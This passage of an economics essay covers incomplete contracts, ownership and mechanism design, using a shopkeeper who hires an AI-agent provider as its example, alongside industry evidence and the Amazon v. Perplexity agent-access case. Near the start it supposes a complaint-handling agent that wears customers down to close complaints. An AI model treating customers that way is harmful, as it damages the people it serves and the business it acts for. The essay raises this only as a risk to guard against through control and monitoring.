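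This parallel rests on the model, since none of these studies involved AI agents, and it is imperfect. In the model, the saving is real and exceeds the harm. A fee for closing a complaint only moves money from the shopkeeper to the provider, so wearing a customer down may create no value. In the model, the government can also see the harm, even though it cannot prove it. The shopkeeper may not know why customers have stopped coming back, and so might approve a harmful method. However, the agent's messages leave a written record, which makes its conduct easier to check than a prison guard's.

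Effort also costs much less when software does the work. If the contractor's cost of effort in the worked example were halved, the contractor would choose *e* = 400, and the loss to society would double from 50 to 100. A software agent that can try thousands of ways to close a complaint may find the harmful ones sooner than a human contractor would.

The agent's own training also shapes what it pursues, so changing the provider's fee may not reliably change what the agent does.

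Unlike a government with a single prison, the shopkeeper can usually find another provider, as long as her instructions will work with its agent. How much she should rely on this depends on the task. If the agent resizes product photographs, she can see a bad result and have it redone, so she can leave the method to the provider. If it handles complaints, damage is slow to appear and hard to trace, so she has good reason to keep control of the methods, even if the service costs more.

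## Checking whether a better contract could replace ownership

Keeping control of the methods may cost the shopkeeper more, so she should check whether a better contract would protect her instead. Maskin and Tirole argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that people in property-rights models are rational enough to get around the gaps in their contracts, whoever owns the assets.

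### Contracts about payoffs

Suppose the shopkeeper will need a new software tool next year. The right tool will be worth $500 to her and any other will be worth nothing, but neither she nor the provider can describe the right one yet. They can sign a contract now under which the provider later presents a tool, and she either takes it for $500 or pays nothing. The provider would earn the full value of the right tool, so it has a strong incentive to work out what she needs. The provider can pay the shopkeeper her share of the gain when they sign.

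Maskin and Tirole mention this arrangement as a special case. More generally, people who know roughly what payoffs to expect, as the theory assumes, can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once they learn them. It is difficult to get them to report those details honestly when a court cannot check them.

In Maskin and Tirole's procedure, one party lists the actions that have turned out to be possible and states what each is worth to both sides. The other party can challenge the list. If the provider claims that a change is worth $300 to it, the shopkeeper can offer it a choice between the change and $310. If the provider still picks the change, it has understated the change's value and pays a large penalty. The shopkeeper pays an even larger penalty if her challenge fails. To avoid going through the whole list, one party can first propose a single action, and the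 parties use the full procedure only if the other side pays a small fee to reject the proposal.

Hart uses the coal mine to show how a contract could make ownership unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager who owned the mine could earn 100 − 0.6*c* by selling elsewhere, where *c* is her cost of supplying the power plant. If the plant can push her earnings down to this amount, she keeps 60% of any cost savings. A contract could instead pay her 100 + 0.4*c* for supplying the plant. After costs, she would again earn 100 − 0.6*c*, so she would have the same incentive to cut costs without owning the mine. To set the payment, the contract needs only an honest report of *c*.

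The argument has exceptions. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue after hard work and red otherwise, although nobody cares about the colour. Parties who foresaw this could agree to pay for blue widgets. If they didn't foresee it, no procedure can make pay depend on colour later, because by then colour doesn't affect what either side wants. Pay would have to depend on the widgets' quality, which is partly luck. The shopkeeper should therefore specify any evidence of effort in advance, such as a record of the provider's tests, even if she leaves much else open.

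### Report, challenge and fine

Maskin and Tirole build on a procedure that John Moore and Rafael Repullo published in 1988. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain it with a good that is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both parties can see the quality, but a court cannot. They want the buyer to pay the true value, so their contract sets out these steps:

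1. The buyer reports "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer pays 14 and the procedure ends.
2. After "low", the seller can accept the report and receive 10, or challenge it.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party, and may then buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer takes this offer, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays 9 to the third party as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

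The table shows what each side gets after a report of "low". It leaves out the buyer's fine, which the buyer has already paid when the offer comes.

| True quality | Buyer's gain from taking the offer | Buyer's gain from refusing | Seller's gain from challenging | Seller's gain from accepting the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 − 6 = 8 | 14/2 = 7 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 10 |
| Low | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10/2 = 5 | 10/2 − 9 = −4 | 10 |

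The buyer takes the offer only if the quality is high, so the seller challenges only a false report. A buyer who lied about a high-quality good would pay 9 + 6 for something worth 14 and lose 1, whereas an honest buyer loses nothing. Both sides can work this out in advance, so the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

### If the parties can renegotiate

The shopkeeper's contract for the new tool lets her refuse to pay $500 once the provider has built the right tool, and offer $250 instead. The provider will probably accept, because the contract gives it nothing if she refuses. A provider that expects this has less reason to build the tool, so the hold-up problem returns. Yao and colleagues' AI agents had the same problem when the buyer could let an option lapse and renegotiate.

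Hart and Moore, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Ilya Segal, in a paper of the same year, used renegotiation to defend the theory. Hart explains that their results require assuming that the parties can always renegotiate, cannot pay fines to a third party, and do not mind risk.

The assumptions about fines and risk matter because a court that hears two conflicting reports cannot tell who lied. Fining both parties would discourage either from lying, but the money has to go to a third party, since a fine paid by one to the other would reward the recipient. Parties who dislike risk could instead agree on a lottery that makes them both worse off without paying anyone else. Maskin and Tirole show that their result then holds even if the parties can renegotiate.

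Segal's argument also depends on complexity. If the parties might want any one of a huge number of products and will only learn which one later, the best contract they can write is hardly better than none.

Maskin and Tirole respond that people as rational as the theory assumes should be able to find a way to commit not to renegotiate. Hart is uncomfortable with the assumptions behind the defence, and Moore admits that economists still have no watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete. But Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, accepts what economists have learned from the theory about ownership and objects only to its foundations.

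### If the parties have slight doubts

The simple procedure also requires both parties to be certain of the good's quality. Aghion and colleagues consider what happens if each party occasionally misjudges it. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, the seller is wrong about once in 100 times, and the buyer about once in 10,000.

A seller who trusts the buyer to be honest may believe the quality is high and then hear the buyer report "low". One of them has made a mistake, and with these figures the seller should now think there is a 99.5 percent chance that the quality is low, and so should not challenge the report. But the buyer can predict this and will report "low" for a high-quality good to save 4, so the seller was wrong to expect honesty.

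Aghion and colleagues prove that for pricing rules like this one, any such procedure can have a bad outcome under some pattern of doubts, even when the doubts are arbitrarily small. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that they allow too many kinds of doubt, since people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. Ruling out some of those doubts might save another procedure, but the one in this example fails even though the buyer knows the good's value better than the seller does.

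These doubts also restore a role for ownership. Aghion and colleagues find that if only one side learns what the good is worth, a contract can come close to the right investment only if someone has an outside option, which owning an asset can provide.

### How people use the procedure

In laboratory tests, people often lied even when both sides knew the value exactly (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018, *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*). An earlier version, *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* (2014), attributes the lying to participants' doubts that their partners would act rationally.

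Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that anger was also a problem. In their experiment, a seller's effort affected how much a good was worth to a buyer, who then reported a value between 100 and 300. A report of 100 set the price at 70, and each unit above 100 raised the price by 0.75. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could then buy the good for 5 more than the reported value. If the buyer refused to buy, the seller also paid 250.

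A buyer who values a good at 260 pays 190 if they report that value honestly, but only 175 if they report 240. If the seller challenges this lie, the buyer can still gain 15 by taking the good for 245. If the buyer refuses it, the seller loses 745, which is the 495 the seller would have received plus the fine of 250. A buyer willing to give up just over 2 cents to make the seller lose a dollar will therefore refuse.

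Fehr and colleagues found that buyers very often refused, even though they had lied. Buyers regularly told small lies, and sellers challenged these only about 20 percent of the time. This was sensible, because in the example a seller who cares only about money should challenge only if the chance of a refusal is below 43 percent. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported that most participants opted out of the procedure when they could.

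The experimenters then changed the procedure so that the buyer and seller report a value simultaneously, and the seller immediately pays a fine if the reports differ. When the buyer lies, an honest seller has already lost money, so the seller is more likely to be angry enough to challenge the lie and no longer risks a further fine by doing so. This version produced high rates of truth-telling, although in theory the two parties could also settle on the same false report. Contracts can therefore get closer to Maskin and Tirole's ideal than the first experiments suggested, but only if whoever writes them can predict how people will react to being accused.

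### Contracts as reference points

In 2017, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, Hart knew of no real contract that used such a procedure. Judges could have learned to enforce these contracts by then, so he concluded that the parties themselves are not fully rational. He and John Moore had already proposed another account of what contracts do in 2008, based on people's sense of fairness.

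In this account, people regard a contract as fair if they signed it while they still had other partners to choose from. The contract then becomes the reference point for what each side feels entitled to. Even a detailed contract leaves room to do a job less well than one could, and people who feel badly treated use that room. Hart and Moore call this shading. An agent provider might answer the shopkeeper's questions slowly, or run her agent on a cheaper model that the contract allows.

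Suppose a job costs the seller *c* and is worth *v* to the buyer. If the contract lets the buyer name the price later, the buyer will offer barely more than *c*. The seller, who hoped for *v*, accepts but feels cheated of *v* − *c*, and shades enough to cost the buyer a fraction θ of that amount. The buyer will not raise the offer to prevent this, because raising it by a dollar reduces the loss from shading by less than a dollar. Fixing the price when they sign avoids the loss, because the seller then has no reason to feel cheated.

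A fixed price has its own cost when circumstances can change. In Hart's example, the job is worth 20 to the buyer and normally costs the seller 10, but with probability π it costs 16. At a fixed price of 10, the seller will not do the job if the cost is 16. If the buyer may choose any price from 10 to 16, the job always gets done, but a seller who receives 10 resents not getting the other 6. The buyer's expected payoffs are

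$$\text{fixed: }\ 10(1-\pi)\qquad\qquad \text{flexible: }\ (10-6\theta)(1-\pi)+4\pi$$

If θ is one-half and π is 0.2, the buyer gets 8 with the fixed price and 6.4 with the flexible contract. Without shading, the flexible contract would be better, giving the buyer 8.8.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this in an experiment published in 2011, which Hart describes with the same simplified figures. Each buyer chose a fixed or a flexible contract, and two sellers then competed for it in an auction. The lowest price started at 10 and rose until one of them accepted, usually almost at once. After learning the cost, a buyer with a flexible contract chose a price up to 16. The seller could then shade, which cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot.

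Buyers often chose the fixed price and earned more with it, though the flexible contract would always have been the better choice if sellers were purely selfish and so never shaded. Buyers with flexible contracts paid more than 10 when the cost was low, yet sellers still shaded a good deal. Sellers rarely shaded under the fixed price, although the buyer got nearly all the gain. They seem to have accepted a poor deal when competition had set the price.

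Later experiments weaken the case for fixed prices somewhat. Flexible contracts did better when buyers could explain beforehand how they would set the price, and in one study with free discussion, they outperformed fixed ones. But allowing renegotiation helped fixed contracts, because the job could then go ahead even when the cost was high.

Hart and Moore use the idea to explain employment. To limit resentment, the parties fix the pay and leave only the choice of task open. The seller is an employee if the buyer chooses the task, and an independent contractor otherwise. The shopkeeper and the provider could similarly agree at the start on a monthly fee and on who chooses the agent's tasks, so that they don't argue about both later. Ownership still matters in this account because it affects what each side could get elsewhere and what each side feels entitled to.

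### Promises that depend on future business

People who expect to keep dealing with each other can also rely on relational contracts, the economists' term for promises that no court would enforce. Grossman and Hart were unsure how reputation affects who should own what, but in 2002 George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy showed that ownership affects how much each side can gain by breaking a promise.

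Suppose, again with invented figures, that the provider improves the shop's workspace every month and the shopkeeper has promised a $200 bonus in return. The improvement is worth $300 to her, and another shop would normally pay $100 for it. If she owns the workspace, she already has the improvement and can save $200 by not paying.

If the provider owns the workspace and either side breaks the promise, the provider and the shopkeeper bargain and settle on a price halfway between the other shop's offer and $300. In a normal month, that price is $200, so neither side gains by breaking the promise. If the other shop offers $260, the price would be $280, and the provider could gain $80 by breaking the promise. If the other shop offers nothing, the price would be $150, and the shopkeeper could save $50.

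Each side keeps a promise if it would lose more from the end of the relationship than it would gain by breaking its word. Suppose working together is worth an extra $15 a month to the two of them, and they discount the future at 10 percent a month, mainly because the relationship might end anyway. Their future together is then worth $15/0.1 = $150. This is enough if the provider owns the workspace, because the provider needs a stake of $80 and the shopkeeper needs one of $50, for a total of $130, but the shopkeeper would need a stake of $200 if she owned it. If a bonus of $100 were enough to motivate the provider, the shopkeeper would need a stake of only $100 as owner, and her ownership would be the safer arrangement.

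Repeated dealing can therefore make up for some of what a contract leaves out, but ownership still matters. Repeated dealing also conflicts with another safeguard, instructions that work with any provider's agent. These help the shopkeeper leave a bad provider, but they weaken unwritten promises because both sides would lose less if the relationship ended.

### Whether AI would close the gaps

AI could make detailed contracts much cheaper to write. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) considers the effect using a model by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry. The model separates the cost of writing a contract from the cost of proving later that somebody broke it.

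Writing costs rise quickly with detail. A contract that recognises 10 levels of performance has to distinguish 45 pairs of levels, and one with 20 has to distinguish 190, but each new level improves fewer decisions. The parties pay to prove only what actually happens, so proof costs stay more nearly in proportion to the benefits. Corrao and colleagues find that writing costs, however small, always make the best contract incomplete, while proof costs do not.

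Rinehart infers that AI should lead to more complete contracts. But the same result implies that contracts would still have gaps unless writing them became free.

The biggest change for the shopkeeper would probably be in pricing. An AI system could write the detailed pricing rules she has no time to write and warn her about events she had not considered, such as a competitor's offer for her customer list.

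Cheap monitoring would help with conduct that leaves a record. Her contract could limit how many photographs the agent may ask for before it settles a complaint, and software could check every conversation. Some terms, such as a spending limit that the payment system enforces, might not need a court. But a complete record of the agent's messages would not show why a customer never came back. Rinehart doubts that courts would accept data logs, model weights or a model's own explanations as proof.

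AI agents might also follow Maskin and Tirole's procedures better than people do. Yao and colleagues' agents mostly acted like the self-interested players in a textbook, who would take the offer of 245 instead of refusing it out of anger. That would remove the problem Fehr and colleagues found, but not the theoretical one Aghion and colleagues found, because even a calm seller would doubt its own judgement and let the lie pass.

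The law may slow this down. Rinehart points out that every US state restricts who may draft legal documents for others, and expects courts to reject contracts that two AI agents negotiate by themselves. That may be too pessimistic, since UNCITRAL's Model Law would uphold automated contracts wherever a state adopts it.

Long contracts are also risky for small businesses. If the provider's software drafts 2,000 clauses that the shopkeeper cannot judge, she may sign away rights that a shorter contract would have left with her. She could check the clauses with her own AI system, but she would then depend on its provider. A detailed contract can replace control over prices, because she can check each price against the written rule, but she still needs the right to stop the agent's messages about complaints.

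## Checking the theory against evidence from real industries

Economists have tried to test the theory's prediction that an asset will usually belong to the party whose investment matters more, counting only investment that a contract cannot cover. This is hard because researchers usually cannot measure effort that a court could not verify. The prediction also depends on marginal returns (what one more unit of effort would earn) both with and without the asset, and company accounts show at most one of the two.

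Economists had already gathered a lot of evidence on mergers, but most of it tested Williamson's theory, which predicts that a buyer and a supplier are more likely to merge when they would lose a lot by parting. The property-rights theory can easily give a different prediction. In the worked example, a shopkeeper who owned the workspace could earn 8x with another provider. If switching also cost her a flat 30, she would have more to lose from a breakdown, so there would be a stronger reason to merge under Williamson's theory. But each unit of her effort would still bring her 10, so she would invest the same amount, and the property-rights theory would predict the same owner as before.

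The theories can also make opposite predictions. If a supplier's effort that isn't covered by the contract becomes more valuable within the relationship, Williamson's theory favours a merger, while Grossman and Hart's favours leaving the supplier in control of its assets. Whinston (2003), in *On the Transaction Cost Determinants of Vertical Integration*, compared the two sets of predictions and concluded that the extensive evidence for Williamson's theory reveals little about the property-rights theory.

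### Who owns an insurance agent's client list

Grossman and Hart applied their theory to American insurance, where the main asset in question is the list of policyholders. Some insurers own the list, so they can keep selling to the clients when an agent leaves, and the agent cannot take those clients elsewhere. Other insurers sell through independent agents, who own their lists. If such an agent stops working with an insurer, the insurer may not approach the agent's clients.

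Agents can make clients more likely to renew by choosing suitable policies and dealing with claims quickly. The insurer cannot verify this work, so it delays part of the reward. The agent loses money on the first sale and makes it back on renewals. Suppose, with invented figures, that winning a lasting client costs the agent $340 and each renewal costs $20, while the insurer pays $100 for the first sale and $100 for each renewal. The agent breaks even at the third renewal. If the insurer decides to withdraw from the region's car insurance market and raises its prices there, clients will leave before then. An agent who owns the client list can move them to another insurer and keep earning commission. An agent who does not own it cannot recover the full cost of winning them, and may foresee this and do less for clients from the start.

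If agents own the client list, an agent may move clients to another company just because it pays the agent more, and the insurer needs the agent's permission to offer them a new product. The insurer therefore has less reason to spend money on finding clients. Grossman and Hart predict that agents will own the list where renewals depend heavily on their work, and that insurers will own it elsewhere. Whole life insurance runs for a long time and its customers seldom switch, so the agent's later work matters less than it does for car or fire insurance.

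The figures fit this prediction. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65 percent of premiums in property-casualty insurance, which includes car and fire policies, but only about 12 percent in life insurance. Within life insurance, a similar difference appeared between types of policy. In one survey, 46.2 percent of agents said they frequently sold term policies, which need renewing every few years, through companies that leave the list with the agent, but only 19.4 percent said they frequently sold whole life policies that way.

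Howard Marvel had offered another explanation in 1982. If an insurer pays for advertising that brings in a client, an independent agent could pass that client to a company that advertises less and pays a higher commission. The insurer can prevent this by using exclusive agents, who may sell only its policies. In support, Marvel found that insurers with exclusive agents spent more on advertising.

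Grossman and Hart reply that a customer attracted by one insurer's particular benefits has little reason to accept another's policy. If the advertising only persuades people that they need insurance, an exclusive agent doesn't solve the problem, because customers can find a cheaper company in the Yellow Pages. They also say that Marvel doesn't explain the gap between life and property-casualty insurance, but they accept that an insurer which advertises the quality of its agents might need exclusivity to recover the cost. The advertising figures fit both accounts. The gap between the two kinds of insurance favours Grossman and Hart, but they did not measure effort, and the two businesses differ in many other ways.

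### Truck drivers and on-board computers

A stronger test would follow an industry as something contracts could not cover becomes easy to check. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found such a change in American trucking. On-board computers could record a truck's speed and how hard the driver accelerated or braked. They were very rare in 1987, but by 1992 nearly 35 percent of the trucks that company drivers took on trips of 500 miles or more had one.

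Before then, a trucking company knew whether a driver had arrived on time but little about what happened on the road. Drivers may prefer to drive fast, which wears out the truck, and then take a long break. Drivers who own their trucks pay for the wear, so they have a reason to drive gently. But they can also refuse a load. This matters most when the company's dispatcher has found cargo for the return trip, often at the last minute. An owner can drive away without the cargo, while a company driver who quits far from home has to find another way back.

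Baker and Hubbard therefore expected drivers to own their trucks more often on long trips, where careless driving is harder to detect, and when pulling trailers that usually come back empty, such as those for logs or livestock. They used a government survey covering 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The table gives the share of trucks owned by their drivers.

| Usual distance from base | Trailers that usually return empty, 1987 | Other trailers, 1987 | All trucks, 1987 | All trucks, 1992 |
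|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 13.6% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50–200 miles | 19.8% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 28.6% | 20.8% | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All distances | 18.1% | 14.0% | 14.6% | 10.1% |

To see whether the computers contributed to the fall in driver ownership, they sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans from California. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers. In the main comparison of 426 groups, a rise in adoption from zero to 20 percent was associated with an 8 percent fall in the share of drivers who owned their trucks, and a 15 percent fall on long hauls.

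Companies might have bought computers because they already planned to use more of their own drivers. To allow for this, Baker and Hubbard used the type of cargo to predict adoption, since insurers and customers may want closer monitoring of some cargoes, such as petroleum, regardless of who owns the truck. The estimated effect was larger with this method. They conclude that the computers accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall.

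Fuel use offers some support for this explanation. Long-haul trucks with a trip recorder, a simple type of computer, got 0.29 more miles per gallon than trucks without a computer when driven by company drivers, but only 0.13 more when driven by their owners. The gap between these two figures is only weakly significant, and there was no such gap for a more advanced type of computer.

Other results are weaker. On short trips, more computers were associated with more ownership by drivers. Baker and Hubbard attribute this to how they grouped the trucks. A simpler calculation using all 3,676 groups showed no clear effect, though nearly half of those groups had no owner-drivers in either year and so could not have lost any.

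The study also supports a slightly different theory from Grossman and Hart's. Owners drive carefully because they keep the truck's resale value, which is a form of residual income, whereas in the 1986 model ownership works by improving a party's fallback payoff. Control and income may be hard to separate here. Baker and Hubbard point out that a company that controlled a truck but had no stake in its value would use it for the jobs hardest on the engine.

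### Contracts between internet companies

Trucking surveys record who owns what, but not what the contracts say. In *Links and Hyperlinks*, Elfenbein and Lerner (2001) examined more than 100 contracts that internet portals such as Yahoo and Lycos signed with other companies between 1995 and 1999.

In one of these contracts, from February 1999, Lycos and the car-buying service Autobytel agreed to create a jointly branded website. Autobytel would design, run and pay for the site and keep the rights to all customer data, while Lycos would receive only summary profiles. This roughly fits the theory, because the company that did most of the work kept the resulting asset.

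To compare contracts, the researchers recorded which side had to do more of five jobs, including developing the site's material, hosting it and serving customers. The portal's partner usually did most of them. *Designing Alliance Contracts* (Elfenbein and Lerner, 2003), a companion paper on the same 106 contracts, reports that ownership and control broadly followed the property-rights theory. It also reports support for Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's prediction that the wrong party may end up as owner if the right one has little money or bargaining power, like the shopkeeper who could not afford to buy the workspace.

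Some patterns fit the theory less well. Ownership and control did not always go together, although Grossman and Hart treat them as nearly the same thing. The measure of effort is also indirect, because it records work that the contract required, while the theory concerns work that a contract cannot specify. The sample contains only agreements important enough for at least one company to disclose to the US securities regulator, so it excludes deals between two large, established firms.

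### Manufacturers and their suppliers

Evidence from British factories distinguishes the two theories more clearly. In *Vertical Integration and Technology*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2010) used plant-level data to study when manufacturers own the production of their inputs. They took each industry's technology intensity as a sign of how much its investments matter. Integration was more likely when the buyer's industry was technology-intensive, and less likely when the supplier's was. Both patterns were stronger when the input made up a large part of the buyer's costs.

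In the property-rights theory, the buyer's and supplier's investments have opposite effects on the appeal of a merger because a merger strengthens the buyer's incentives and weakens the supplier's. We would not expect this pattern if any specialised investment made a merger more attractive. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the results generally held when they changed the measure of technology or the method of estimation. Still, these are correlations between industries, and technology intensity is only a rough measure of effort that nobody can write into a contract.

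International trade provides much more data, because customs officials record goods that cross borders, and some countries also record whether the buyer and seller belong to the same company. Antràs (2013), in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, reviews how economists have used these records. International contracts are often weak, since it may be unclear which country's law applies and local courts may favour local firms. Ownership does not eliminate opportunism, though. Antràs cites a consultant's memoir about Western companies in China, in which suppliers raised prices at the last minute and joint ventures did not solve the problem.

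Most of this research uses a model in which a company supplies design and marketing, and a foreign manufacturer supplies a component that is useless to anyone else. If they are separate and bargaining fails, both get nothing, so they split the revenue equally. If the company owns the manufacturer, it can dismiss the manager and seize the components already made, but it then earns only a fraction δ of the revenue. It gets this fallback plus half of the rest, so its share is

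$$\delta+\tfrac12(1-\delta)=\tfrac12(1+\delta)$$

If δ is 0.4, the company's share rises from 50 to 70 percent, leaving the manufacturer with 30 percent. The company then has more reason to invest in design, and the manufacturer has less reason to invest in the component. Owning the manufacturer is therefore worthwhile if the company's contribution matters enough.

In a 2003 paper, Antràs found that trade within companies makes up a larger share of US imports in industries that use more capital. This fits the model if the company supplies most of the capital. But capital-intensive industries differ from others in many ways, and Antràs admits that trade economists have made little progress in measuring the marginal returns the theory depends on.

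### Factories in China

Feenstra and Hanson (2005), in *Ownership and Control in Outsourcing to China*, found that when goods are assembled in China for export, one side tends to own the factory while the other controls the purchase of inputs. Most often, the foreign company owns the factory and the local managers control the purchase of inputs. This arrangement is especially common in the southern coastal provinces, where a factory can most easily find other export customers.

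Splitting control makes sense if both parties' efforts matter, as Grossman and Hart argued. But Feenstra and Hanson estimated how specialised the investments were by fitting a property-rights model to the data, so their estimates depend partly on that model being right. The results for contracts also need care, because an earlier version of the paper estimated that courts were least likely to enforce contracts along the southern coast, whereas the published abstract describes contracting costs there as the lowest.

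All these studies try to explain who owns an asset, but very few measure how much having the wrong owner hurts a firm's performance. Eppinger (2019), in *Optimal Ownership and Firm Performance*, studied China's relaxation of its limits on foreign ownership, which let multinational companies change how much of their Chinese firms they controlled. Firms that changed their ownership in response increased output by up to 34 percent within two years, and their productivity improved later. The effect is large, though 34 percent is an upper figure rather than a typical one. A new foreign owner may also bring money and technology, which would raise output even if nobody's bargaining position had changed.

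### Ownership and shared knowledge

Some recent work emphasises a different benefit of ownership, which is that it helps companies transfer knowledge. *A Theory of Firm Boundaries and Knowledge Sharing* (Fadeev and Powell, 2026) cites two empirical papers that argue for this, one by Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson (2014) and one by Mert Demirer and Ömer Karaduman (2025). Fadeev and Powell's own paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

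In one hypothetical case, two carmakers each have a secret technique and want to build a car together in one plant. Only the plant's owner runs production, so it can use its own technique without revealing it. The other carmaker must share its secret with the owner and may hold some of it back. General Motors had a similar problem with its parts maker, Delphi. Rival carmakers were reluctant to buy from Delphi while General Motors owned it, partly because they feared Delphi would pass their designs to General Motors. General Motors separated from Delphi in 1999, and Delphi said this would help it win contracts from other carmakers.

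If knowledge is often the reason for a merger, some patterns in the earlier studies may have more than one cause. For example, a technology-intensive manufacturer might buy its supplier both to protect its designs and to strengthen its bargaining position.

### Managers who own nothing

Bengt Holmström raised a more basic objection, that the theory describes firms unlike most large companies. In the models, a buyer and a seller each own assets and bargain with each other. In a large company, the firm owns nearly everything, head office controls the assets on its behalf, and most managers own none of what they manage. Hart partly concedes this by saying that the theory fits partnerships and small companies best. The evidence has a similar bias, because it concerns assets that one person can own and use, such as a truck or a client list.

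Dessein (2012), in *Incomplete Contracts and Firm Boundaries*, tries to extend the theory to include managers who direct other people. In one model, a supplier can work to reduce its costs and can also make changes that help the rest of the business but raise those costs. An independent supplier pays the costs itself, so it works hard to reduce them but resists changes that would raise them. An employee has less reason to save money and is more willing to follow instructions.

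A stripped-down version without any bonuses shows the trade-off. Suppose *e* units of effort save *ve* and cost the supplier *e*²/2. An independent supplier chooses *e* = *v*, for a net gain of *v*²/2, and an employee makes no effort. Suppose also that a fraction *p* of the possible changes would help the business, that each of these is worth 1, and that they cost one-half on average and never more than 1. An employee carries them out when told to, for a net gain of *p*/2, and an independent supplier refuses them all. The company should therefore own the supplier's assets if

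$$p>v^2$$

If *v* is 0.6, for example, ownership is better when more than 36 percent of the possible changes would help.

Dessein also describes models in which the owner makes the decisions directly. In these models, unlike the 1986 model, the parties cannot contract on the decision even at the last moment, so the owner actually uses the right to decide. Eric Van den Steen gives a related explanation of why employees obey. An employee who owns no assets loses more by being dismissed, and an employer who owns the assets loses less by dismissing someone, so the threat of dismissal is more believable.

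These models answer much of Holmström's objection in theory while keeping Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership, but they also make the evidence harder to interpret. In Dessein's model, better cost measurement has two opposite effects. It lets a company reward its employees for saving money, which favours ownership, but it also lets the company reimburse an independent supplier's costs, which favours outsourcing because the supplier has less reason to refuse requests. On-board computers led trucking companies to own more of their trucks, but better monitoring could have the opposite effect in another industry.

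### Which predictions have good support

There is fairly good evidence that ownership responds to the limits of contracts. The trucking study is the most convincing because it follows a change over time, and the insurance figures are consistent with it. Reasonable evidence from several industries and countries also supports the prediction that the party whose investment matters more tends to own the asset, and the British results are hard to explain by hold-up risk alone. But most of these studies infer the importance of an investment from something easier to measure, such as technology or capital.

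Other predictions have little evidence behind them. The portal contracts are the main evidence here that a shortage of money can lead to the wrong owner, and the Chinese reform is the only case here with an estimate of the cost. In the theory, ownership works by changing what each side would get if bargaining failed, but none of these industry studies measures those payoffs directly. Laboratory experiments can set the payoffs, but with small stakes and simple tasks. The industry studies also do not test Hart and Moore's more detailed rules, such as giving an asset to an indispensable person or avoiding joint vetoes.

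Dessein thinks the only general lesson is that ownership affects investment, because predictions about who should own an asset can depend on small details of the model. That seems a little too cautious given how often the same pattern appears. The shopkeeper can reasonably start by asking whose effort outside the contract matters more, but should not rely much on a calculation that favors one owner only slightly.

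## Deciding who controls an agent's use of an account

Control of the shop's marketplace account is harder to assign than control of its workspace, because the marketplace also has some control over the account. The shopkeeper may list pans, answer buyers and place orders there herself, but it is less clear who decides whether software may do these things for her. Zhang and Kemu Xu call the authority to let software use one's account a delegation right. The account holder can withdraw the software's permission at any time, and cannot let it do anything that she may not do herself. The right covers only her use of the account, so it gives her no claim to the platform's servers or data.

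Few people needed to settle who controls an agent's use of an account when account holders used their accounts themselves. Amazon's Conditions of Use, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, prohibit robots and similar "data gathering and extraction tools". That wording can be read to include or exclude a program that buys one frying pan for a customer.

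### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity about a year earlier to keep its agents off the site. Perplexity agreed, but sent agents there again when it released Comet. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, alleging that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user.

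On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She thought Amazon would probably win because it had not permitted this access, even though the customers had. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. In one possible analogy, which Stockopedia quotes, the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that analogy and lifted the injunction. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

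The court based this view on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, and the customer's computer carries them out on Amazon's site, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon had won its injunction by relying on an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the defendant's own systems had sent messages directly through Facebook.

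The Act applies to "whoever" gains access without authorization, which the court took to mean a person. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for using an agent.

The appeals judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since part of it was that Perplexity's Assistant might not pick the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

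### What the ruling leaves open

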